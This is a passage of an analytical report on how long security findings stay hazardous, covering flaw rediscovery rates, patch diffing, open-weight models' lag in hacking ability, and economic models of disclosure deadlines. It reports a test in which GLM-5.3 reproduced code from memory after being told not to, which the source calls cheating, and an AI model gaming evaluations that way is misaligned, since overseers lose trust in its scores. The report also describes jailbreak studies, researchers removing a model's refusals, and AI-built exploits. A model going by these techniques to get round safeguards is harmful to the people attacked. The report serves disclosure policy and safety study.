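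In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used software projects' own records of reported flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

| Program | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
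| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Their first version, published in July 2017, gave a range of 15% to 20% within a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then admitted that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Google's automatic testing system had created many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from one person. The figures in the table come from the October revision. One in five is still a reasonable high estimate, because the Android figure held up after the correction.

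The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits look for different flaws from people who report what they find, and use different techniques. Every flaw in Herr and colleagues' sample had already been reported, in programs that many people were searching. They also counted Google's testing system as a second finder if an outsider had reported the same flaw. That is a fair test of how easy a flaw is to find, but it doesn't show that an attacker found it.

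Neither study observed attackers directly. Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign spies who find the same flaw and keep quiet. Ablon said in a conference talk, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that comparing several private collections would be better. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only until the patch came out, since few people report a flaw that is already fixed. For open-source projects, that window might be as short as seven days, according to someone connected with OpenSSL. Records were also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a severe OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one.

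The gap between the studies is also smaller than it looks. A finder deciding on an embargo has a new flaw, while the 5.7% rate covers both old and new ones. A quarter of the company's exploits lasted less than 1.5 years, which is a loss of about 17% a year. At 5.7% a year, only about 8.5% would have been lost by then. The higher rate is close to what Herr and colleagues found, though the company's own researchers may have disclosed some of those flaws.

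### From a yearly rate to a 90-day risk

If rediscovery is equally likely on every day, the chance that it happens within a time *t* is:

chance of rediscovery = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Here e is about 2.718 and λ is the rate of rediscovery. If a flaw has a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered within a year, λ is −ln(1 − 0.057), or 0.0587 per year. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 1 − e^(−0.0587 × 0.247), or 1.4%.

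| Rate | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 12.7% a year (Herr and colleagues, all programs) | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 20% a year (high estimate from 2017) | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Half within 45 days (assumption) | 37% | 60% | 75% |

The last row is a hypothetical case with much faster rediscovery. In that case, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent 38 rediscoveries for every 100 flaws, compared with fewer than four at the rates from 2017.

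At 20% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 5%. If the second finder is one of ten criminal groups, *s* rises from zero to one tenth. The second finder may also be an honest researcher, so rediscovery would add at most about half a percentage point to the expected value of *s*. By the earlier rule, a deadline reduces damage only if the share of developers who miss it is smaller than *s*. On the 2017 figures, rediscovery alone therefore can't justify a 90-day deadline that 2% of developers miss. Supporters would also have to believe that some attackers had the flaw before the first finder did.

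The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a steady rate of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. By then, 13.9% of Android flaws had a second report, compared with the 2% a steady rate would give. For Chrome, the figures were 6.9% and 0.9%. The method exaggerates this bunching because second reports stop when a patch appears, but some bunching is to be expected, since a new tool or a published idea can send many people to the same code. Heartbleed had existed for years before two groups found it at almost the same time, so a flaw's age is a poor guide to how long it will stay secret once somebody has found it.

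If rediscovery comes early, a shorter deadline prevents less of it than the formula suggests. Within six months, 21.6% of the Android flaws were reported a second time, including 13.9% in the first month. A 30-day deadline would have come too late for that 13.9% and could have prevented at most the remaining 7.7%.

Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues for the same study that researchers had refound 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity grades. This goes against Silvanovich's view that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. It also doesn't support Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws, which has to be justified by the damage those flaws can do.

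### Is rediscovery faster now?

Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both teams report large numbers of flaws and are well placed to know, but neither gave a rate, and both were supporting policies they had already chosen.

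Himanshu Anand, the analyst who built an exploit from React's patches, reported a critical flaw in a company's online shop in late April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it since March. That is ten repeat reports in about six weeks, or about one every four days. But this is one flaw, and Anand wrote about it because it was extreme. Such a high count is not new, since Herr and colleagues found a flaw with 11 duplicate reports in their records from before 2018. The short time is more unusual, though an error in how a shop handles payments may be much easier to find than one in an operating system.

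The closest thing to a measurement is Douglas Bagnall's estimate that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba had more than one reporter. This is a maintainer's estimate for one project, with no count behind it, and he didn't say how far apart the reports were. Assuming a steady rate, if a third of flaws are refound within 90 days, half would be refound within about 154 days. If a third are refound within 30 days, half would be refound within about 51 days, close to the invented case in the table.

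Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Google found an exposed server containing a tool attackers had made to research flaws and build exploits for them. The tool is evidence that attackers are trying to automate this work, but it doesn't show how often they find flaws that honest researchers have already reported.

Anthropic has the records to do better. The confirmed findings on its dashboard include real bugs that others had already reported, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many. The duplicates it removed in November were its own repeat findings, not independent rediscoveries. Still, they suggest that separate searches with the same family of models often find the same flaw, which is a reason to expect outsiders with those models to find it too.

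To measure the rate, Anthropic could record when each embargo began and whether anyone else reported the flaw before it ended. Then:

λ = flaws refound during embargo ÷ total days under embargo

Suppose 5,000 flaws each spend about 60 days under embargo, for a total of 300,000 days, and outsiders report 250 of the flaws. The rate is 0.00083 reports per flaw per day, which gives each flaw about a 7% chance of being reported within 90 days. If half of all flaws were refound within 45 days, outsiders would report about 3,000 of the 5,000. Even imperfect records would distinguish 250 reports from 3,000. The count would omit attackers, who don't report what they find, so the true rate of rediscovery would be higher.

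### How a patch reveals the flaw

An attacker can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after its patch. In open-source software, anyone can see the old and new lines, often with the developer's note explaining the change. In a closed product, the attacker has to compare two versions of the finished program without the source code, which takes more skill. Either way, the changed part shows where the mistake was. If the developer added a check, the old version presumably lacked it. The attacker must still work out how to reach the faulty code from outside and exploit it.

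This last step used to take weeks. The researchers in Ablon and Bogart's study needed a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit. They finished 71% within a month and almost a third within a week. A 30-day pause that started with the patch, before work on the exploit began, would therefore have outlasted most of this work. Anand's 30 minutes isn't directly comparable, because his exploit could only knock a server offline, while professionals building tools for long-term use have to make them reliable. Still, a 30-day pause gives little protection against someone who can build an exploit in a few hours.

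Other projects have drawn the same conclusion. Apereo's *Changes to CAS Security Vulnerability Response* cuts the time between a fix and its wider announcement from four weeks to two for CAS, a program that handles logins. Apereo made the change because AI-assisted analysis lets people understand a fix sooner and automated updates let users install it sooner.

### From notice to attack

Attackers may need very little published information to exploit a flaw. The Langflow project, which makes a tool for building AI applications, disclosed a critical flaw on 17 March 2026. Attackers were using it within 20 hours, before anybody had published a proof of concept, according to *Policy Pulse*. They must have worked from the notice or the fix, unless they already knew about the flaw, and either way, holding back a detailed explanation for 30 days would not have stopped them.

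Langflow is a single case that people remember because it was fast. *Policy Pulse* also cites broader data from the security company Rapid7, in which the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. The first attacks probably came before the listing, but the data excludes flaws that attackers never use, so five days is not the typical time for all flaws.

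The median can also fall without attackers learning about flaws from patches any faster. If attackers use a flaw before it is published, CISA may list it on the day of publication. Suppose ten flaws reach the list 0, 0, 2, 5, 8, 9, 12, 20, 30 and 40 days after publication, which gives a median of 8.5 days. Four more zero-day attacks, each listed on day 0, would lower the median to 3.5 days even if the timing of the other attacks stayed the same. To test whether attackers are learning about flaws from patches sooner, researchers would have to leave out zero-day attacks and measure the time from the patch to the first observed attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that few public records contain both dates.

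### What publication does to attacks

In Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study, attacks increased between twofold and 100,000-fold after disclosure. But the study followed only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, and most flaws never attract an attacker. It also can't separate the effects of the notice, the patch, the explanation and any published exploit, because these often appear close together. The increase therefore doesn't measure what attackers would lose if a finder released the patch but held back the explanation.

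Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full with limited disclosure and found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure, but their total volume did not change. If that is right, secrecy mostly delays attacks. A delay is useful while users are installing a fix, because fewer machines are still vulnerable on day 40 than on day 4, but it is much less useful when no fix is coming.

They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were being reported at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. Now that language models are producing thousands of reports, this finding counts against publishing details while users are still working through a backlog. But finders who publish in full may choose different flaws from those who report privately, which could explain part of the effect. The study also predates the tools that now read patches.

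### Is a 30-day pause still worth having?

Project Zero meant its pause to reduce opportunistic attacks, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Its new assumption of zero delay therefore implies that opportunists can now read patches too.

A pause also keeps the explanation from defenders. Let *r* be the share of attacks in the 30 days that attackers could not carry out without the explanation, and *b* the share that defenders could prevent if they had it. The pause reduces damage only if:

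*r* > *b*

Suppose publishing the explanation with the patch would lead to 100 attacks if defenders did nothing with it. If 60 of those attacks depend on the explanation, a pause leaves 40. If defenders could use the explanation to prevent 30, publishing leaves 70, so the pause is better. If language models reduce that 60 to 20, the pause leaves 80 and publishing is better. Nobody has measured either share, but the share of attacks that depend on the explanation (*r*) is surely falling as more attackers get help from models. The share that defenders could use it to prevent (*b*) may be falling as well, because models can also help defenders find out what a patch does.

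How much a pause can achieve also depends on how quickly users install the fix. If the number of users without the fix halves in each fixed period, the fraction of users' total exposure that falls within the pause is 1 − 2^(−pause/period).

| Half the remaining users install every | Exposure within a 14-day pause | Exposure within a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 62% | 88% |
| 30 days | 28% | 50% |
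| 60 days | 15% | 29% |

A pause therefore helps the slowest users least, although they need it most. Some of them can't install the fix yet because their device's manufacturer hasn't passed it on, a delay Willis called the upstream patch gap. A longer pause would cover more of the time they are exposed, but it might also give manufacturers less reason to hurry.

The two Linux flaws from the spring of 2026 give conflicting evidence about how quickly a public fix leads to an exploit. With Dirty Frag, somebody built an exploit from the public fix within days, as Project Zero would expect. Copy Fail's fix was public for 28 days before Theori released its explanation and exploit, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited only after that release. Attackers may have used it undetected before then, but they could learn from the fix only if they noticed it among the many others in a huge project. Assuming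 no delay between fix and exploit is therefore sensible for a patch that is easy to read and announced as urgent, but too pessimistic for many other patches.

Delaying the explanation of a flaw after a patch is released can still protect users of closed products, where patches are harder to read, and users of programs that few attackers watch. For a critical flaw in a widely used open-source program that already has a public notice, publishing the explanation probably helps defenders more than withholding it hinders attackers, so there is little reason to wait a month.

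Delaying a working exploit is easier to justify than delaying an explanation, because an exploit helps unskilled attackers more and defenders less. Theori released both for Copy Fail on the same day, so we can't tell which one led to the attacks. A finder who is unsure could publish the explanation within a week or two of the patch and the exploit some weeks later. The finder would then have to give defenders another way to test their fixes, such as a harmless check for whether a machine is vulnerable.

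## How fast an AI finding loses its hazard

A finding about what an AI model can do has no fix, so its hazard lasts until others catch up or someone builds a defence. Meanwhile, good models reach more people, so a published finding can become more dangerous before its hazard declines.

### Users, added ability and defences

Suppose an evaluator has found a way to get much better hacking out of AI models and is deciding whether to publish it. The harm that the published method would add in a given month depends on how many people could use it, how much it adds to what they could do anyway, and how much of what they might attack is still undefended:

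hazard = users × added ability × undefended share

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Time since the discovery | Users | Added ability | Undefended share | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Four months | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 240 |
| One year | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 60 |

At first, only ten groups have a model good enough for the method to work, but those groups need the method and nobody has prepared a defence. Four months later, a thousand groups have such a model. Most have worked out much of the method for themselves, and defenders have protected a fifth of the targets. After a year, ten thousand groups have a good enough model, but they would learn almost nothing new from the method.

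The hazard rises as long as the number of users grows faster than the other two factors shrink. Here the number of users grows 100-fold in four months, while the product of the other two factors falls to about a quarter of what it was. Over the next eight months, the number of users grows only tenfold, while that product falls to a fortieth of what it was.

An evaluator who looks only at the 10 in the first row may publish too early, because the method will still be public when the thousand groups arrive. If the hazard changes linearly between the dates, publishing on the first day adds 1,700 units of harm over the year, and publishing after four months adds 1,200. These totals assume that publication doesn't make defenders act faster. If publishing on the first day halved the undefended share at both later dates, it would add only 860 units and would be better than waiting.

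### How far behind open-weight models are

The number of users jumps when an open-weight model reaches a capability that only restricted models had before. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025, and four months behind from January to May 2026. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. The gap on that index in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

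The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work suited to a data analyst to work that needs ten years' experience in security. It then matched each open model to an earlier closed model with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

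AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November, which put it almost seven months behind on this task, compared with four months on the short tasks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

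AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The simulated networks also have no defenders. The short-task result has independent support from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

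Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability.

| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
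|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI's two figures suggest that open-weight models may be catching up in hacking, but the later figures from the other organisations don't confirm or rule this out, because they come from different tests. The models' general lag has, if anything, grown slightly. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers have trained the models on those tests.

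Not everybody can run an open-weight model as soon as it is released. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, many times the memory of a consumer graphics card. People can rent suitable machines, but a criminal may not want to leave a billing record. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less, so the number of possible users grows again some months after the first open release.

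### Why the lag is not a half-life

The four-month lag is a rough estimate of when many more people will be able to use a finding, which is often a reason to expect more harm. In the invented example, the hazard peaks at four months, so it would be wrong to treat the lag as a half-life and conclude that a finding is half as dangerous after four months and a quarter as dangerous after eight.

The lag also does not measure how well defenders have prepared. Two capabilities might both reach open-weight models after four months, with every bank prepared for one by then and no bank prepared for the other.

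A half-life also assumes that the hazard always falls at the same proportional rate. Someone who measured the example only at four and twelve months would see the hazard halve twice in eight months, from 240 to 60, and calculate a half-life of four months. Working backwards, they would estimate the hazard on the first day at 480, although it was actually 10.

Averages can also mislead, because an open-weight model may match last winter's best closed model on average across 70 tasks and still fail at the one that makes a finding dangerous. If closed models improve in jumps, the lag measured before a jump may poorly predict the lag after it. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

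### The falling price

Helen Toner's argument for an adaptation buffer depended on the cost of a given capability falling quickly. AISI recorded what each model cost on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so those costs can be compared directly.

| Earlier closed model | Cost per task | Later open-weight model | Cost per task | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 |
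| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 |

The price fell 2.5-fold in one case and 45-fold in the other. Over a year, the same rates would produce falls of 15-fold and about 9,000-fold, so neither is a sound basis for extrapolation. These are list prices, which also depend on how much profit a company wants.

Larger studies also disagree. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured the cost of running whole tests and found that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year. It attributed only about threefold to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. The method matters because newer models often write far more text to reach an answer, so the price per word can fall much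 faster than the price of the answer.

The difference between $15 and $6 is unimportant for a single attack, but price matters to someone who wants to try thousands of targets. Ten thousand tasks would cost $125,000 with Opus 4.5 and $2,800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a price a small gang could afford. Such a gang will also prefer a model that doesn't report it. Vals AI found a similar difference in simulated attacks on corporate networks, where a run cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, pointed out that defenders also have good reason to use the cheaper model.

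### Catching up with Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best case so far for measuring how long a withheld capability stays rare, because Anthropic announced it on a known date and others have since run the same tests on rival models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | 0 |
| By May | GPT-5.5 also completes AISI's simulated network attack | Under two months |
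| 9 June | Anthropic puts a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release with safeguards | 63 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | 116–146 |
| 29 September | Anthropic announces that similar open-weight models have arrived | 175 |

A second company therefore had a comparable model within weeks, and the public could use one within nine weeks. These releases add few attackers if their safeguards hold, so the date when an open-weight model caught up matters more.

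The first claim that an open-weight model had caught up came in early July, when Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model at detecting flaws. Anthropic, however, was most concerned about its own model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). When Anthropic later gave GLM-5.2 a random selection of 100 exploit-building tasks, it completed none.

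Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was also significantly below the most recent closed models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which asks models to build exploits for Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On the 100 tasks that GLM-5.2 had failed, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview, and 0% for Kimi K3 and another DeepSeek model.

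The two models scored 12.2% and 13.7% on ExploitBench. If the attempts are treated as independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, so it doesn't show that either model is better. The true margin is wider, because repeated attempts at one flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The 4% and 6% differ by two tasks. GLM-5.3 seems about as good as Mythos Preview at building these exploits, though it could be somewhat worse.

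GLM-5.3 looks weaker on other tests. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Z.ai's percentages are much higher than Anthropic's, probably because the two companies counted different things. Z.ai may have included partial exploits as well as complete ones. In a six-hour test on a different benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could finish three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished nine of ten in a similar assessment.

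Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is also evidence that GLM-5.3 did not fully match Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that lag gives a date in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. CAISI's lag of four months gives April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building certain exploits in less than five months, but may still have been behind it in hacking as a whole.

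Anthropic announced the match in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The company sells closed models and benefits if people think open ones are dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October, Epoch AI, an independent tester, reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Anthropic's researchers got a smaller version of the model to combine two publicly known flaws for $20.40, using 20 minutes of their own time and eight hours of the model's. The difference in cost mostly reflects how much work was left for the model to do.

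### What defenders did with the time

The delay was useful to the extent that defenders fixed flaws before August. Anthropic wrote in May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report.

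The undefended share therefore fell much faster for some software than for the rest. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May were probably still unpatched in November, more than two months after GLM-5.3's release. Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks for safety testing and opened its own ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so maintainers with a backlog could have patched only a few flaws during the delay.

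At the end of October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people had begun to call the month "Black October" after a run of critical flaws. He thought the strain on the people who respond to attacks looked like the system working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but he expected the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. A rush of disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws first, but it doesn't show how much harm open-weight models have caused or what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everybody in April.

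### How long jailbreaks keep working

A jailbreak can lose its hazard within days if the developer blocks it, but the best-known early study suggested that jailbreaks can stay hazardous for much longer. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from forums and other public sites. In the later version of the paper, five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models tested, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

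The prompt was public for 240 days, but it may not have worked for all of that time, because the researchers didn't test it every week on each new version of ChatGPT. It did work when they tested it, eight months after it became public, so the developer had evidently not blocked everything that a quick search would turn up. This was in 2023, when developers relied largely on training models to refuse.

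Developers' safeguards have improved, and some are now much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, though they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Publishing a jailbreak for the later model would therefore save other people far more work than publishing one for the earlier model.

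Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But one of them found universal jailbreaks by combining simple public techniques, which suggests that a technique can remain useful long after a particular jailbreak text stops working.

How long a technique keeps working also depends on the model. When Anthropic's researchers tried simple techniques on GLM-5.3 in 2026, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and could prepare for attacks it had chosen itself. If the result is right, techniques that failed against one company's models were highly effective against another's at the same time, and attackers will use the model on which they work.

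People may not need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because they can alter the model itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused only 6% of harmful requests. Altered copies of other models are already easy to find online. Publishing another jailbreak for such a model therefore adds little hazard, except from people who use the model through a company's service and can't alter it.

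### Why an old method can come back

A stronger model can make an old jailbreak dangerous because some techniques demand a skill that early models lacked. An early model fails to understand the disguised request and gives a useless answer, so the technique looks harmless until a better model can follow it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* seems to describe such a case. Judging by its title, an attack that people had associated with fine-tuned models also works on ordinary ones.

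A technique can also keep the same success rate while the answers get more harmful. A jailbreak that works half the time might have produced poor hacking advice on a 2023 model, but on a 2026 model it might produce a working exploit. Someone who judged the jailbreak safe to publish in 2023 based that judgment on what models could do then.

A new company may also not have trained its model against techniques that its competitors blocked years before, and an established company may release a new way to access its model without the usual filters. An evaluator who concludes that an old jailbreak no longer works therefore has to test it again when a more capable model appears. If it works, the hazard has risen even though nobody has published anything new.

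### Scores and methods

An evaluation produces a score and a method for getting it, and the score usually loses its hazard sooner. Within months several companies may have a model that does as well, and competitors then learn nothing new from the score. A good method, such as dividing the work among several copies of a model, can also work with later models.

Suppose a method doubles a model's success rate. It raises today's model from 5% to 10% of tasks, but it might raise next year's from 30% to 60%, a gain six times as large. The method could also stop adding anything if, for example, it helps a model divide up its work and a stronger model can do that unaided. An evaluator can measure the method's effect by running each new model with and without it. If the difference shrinks from one model to the next, there is less reason to keep the method secret.

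Anthropic seems to expect its methods to remain hazardous. In May it published summary figures on Mythos Preview's findings, but only qualifying customers' security teams could get, on request, the instructions and software that Anthropic and its partners had used with the model. Those tools also improve the results of models that anyone can use, so an attacker could benefit from them without access to Mythos Preview.

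Scores also go out of date because models learn the tests. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which helped it see what had changed (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In some runs this gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what it had already found. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, and cutting off the internet doesn't prevent it.

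A high score on such a test may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen. If newer models have seen more of the test material, an open-weight model released in August also has an advantage over a closed one released in February, and the lag between them looks shorter than it is.

### Biology is slower

AISI cautions that its results for hacking are not evidence about other capabilities. Biology is the clearest case where they might not apply. Someone can retry a failed exploit a minute later at almost no cost, but a mistake in the laboratory may waste a week's work and require new materials, and the cause is often unclear. Much of the necessary skill comes from practice, so a person with complete instructions may still fail.

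Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

| | With language models | Internet only |
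|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The percentages for the whole sequence correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly lowered a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them.

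The trial is good evidence that a novice with a mid-2025 model could rarely do the whole job, but it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. The participants were also beginners, whereas a trained biologist already has the skill and might need only one missing piece of information.

Fewer people can use a biological finding, and their number grows slowly because training and equipment spread slowly. The undefended share in the earlier formula can also stay close to 1 for years while scientists look for a vaccine. If 20 people can use a finding, the added ability is 0.5 and there is no defence, the hazard is 10 today and may still be about 10 in three years, long after today's models have become obsolete. If a later model could coach novices well enough for 20% of them to complete such work instead of 5%, four times as many novices could use instructions published years earlier.

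## Choosing a release delay that can be defended

A finder has to choose a release date before anyone knows how quickly the finding will become less hazardous. Economists studied this choice for software flaws in the 2000s. Part of their reasoning depends on a developer who will respond to a deadline, but some of it applies to AI findings that nobody can fix.

### The planner and the developer

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a developer and a planner that acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC. The planner announces how long it will keep a flaw secret, and the developer then decides when to release a patch. The developer usually patches later than would be best for society. In models of this kind, it does so because working faster costs it more, while much of the harm from attacks falls on its users. The planner can shorten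 the period of secrecy so that a late patch hurts the developer more.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Producing a patch by day *t* costs the developer 3,600/*t* units, so halving the time doubles the cost. Until the patch is released, attackers do 1 unit of damage a day while the flaw is secret and 16 a day once it is public. The patch protects everyone immediately. The developer bears a quarter of the damage.

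If the flaw stays secret and the developer patches on day *t*, the developer's own costs are 3,600/*t* + *t*/4, which are lowest on day 120. If the flaw is public from the start, they are 3,600/*t* + 4*t*, which are lowest on day 30. With a deadline between those two days, the developer does best by patching on the deadline.

| Planner publishes on | Developer patches on | Cost of the patch | Damage to users | Total |
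|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Day 15 | Day 30 | 120 | 255 | 375 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| No date before the patch | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

A 60-day deadline is better than publishing at once or waiting for the patch. Publishing at once gets the fastest patch but exposes users to every attacker for a month, while waiting lets the developer take four months. Below 30 days, a shorter deadline no longer speeds up the developer and only exposes users for longer, which is what developers feared when Project Zero consulted them about cutting the deadline immediately.

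The best deadline also depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw. If they secretly do 4 units of damage a day instead of 1, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30. Project Zero and Anthropic have moved toward shorter deadlines for the same reason. But the developer also has more to lose in this case, so it would patch on day 60 even without a deadline.

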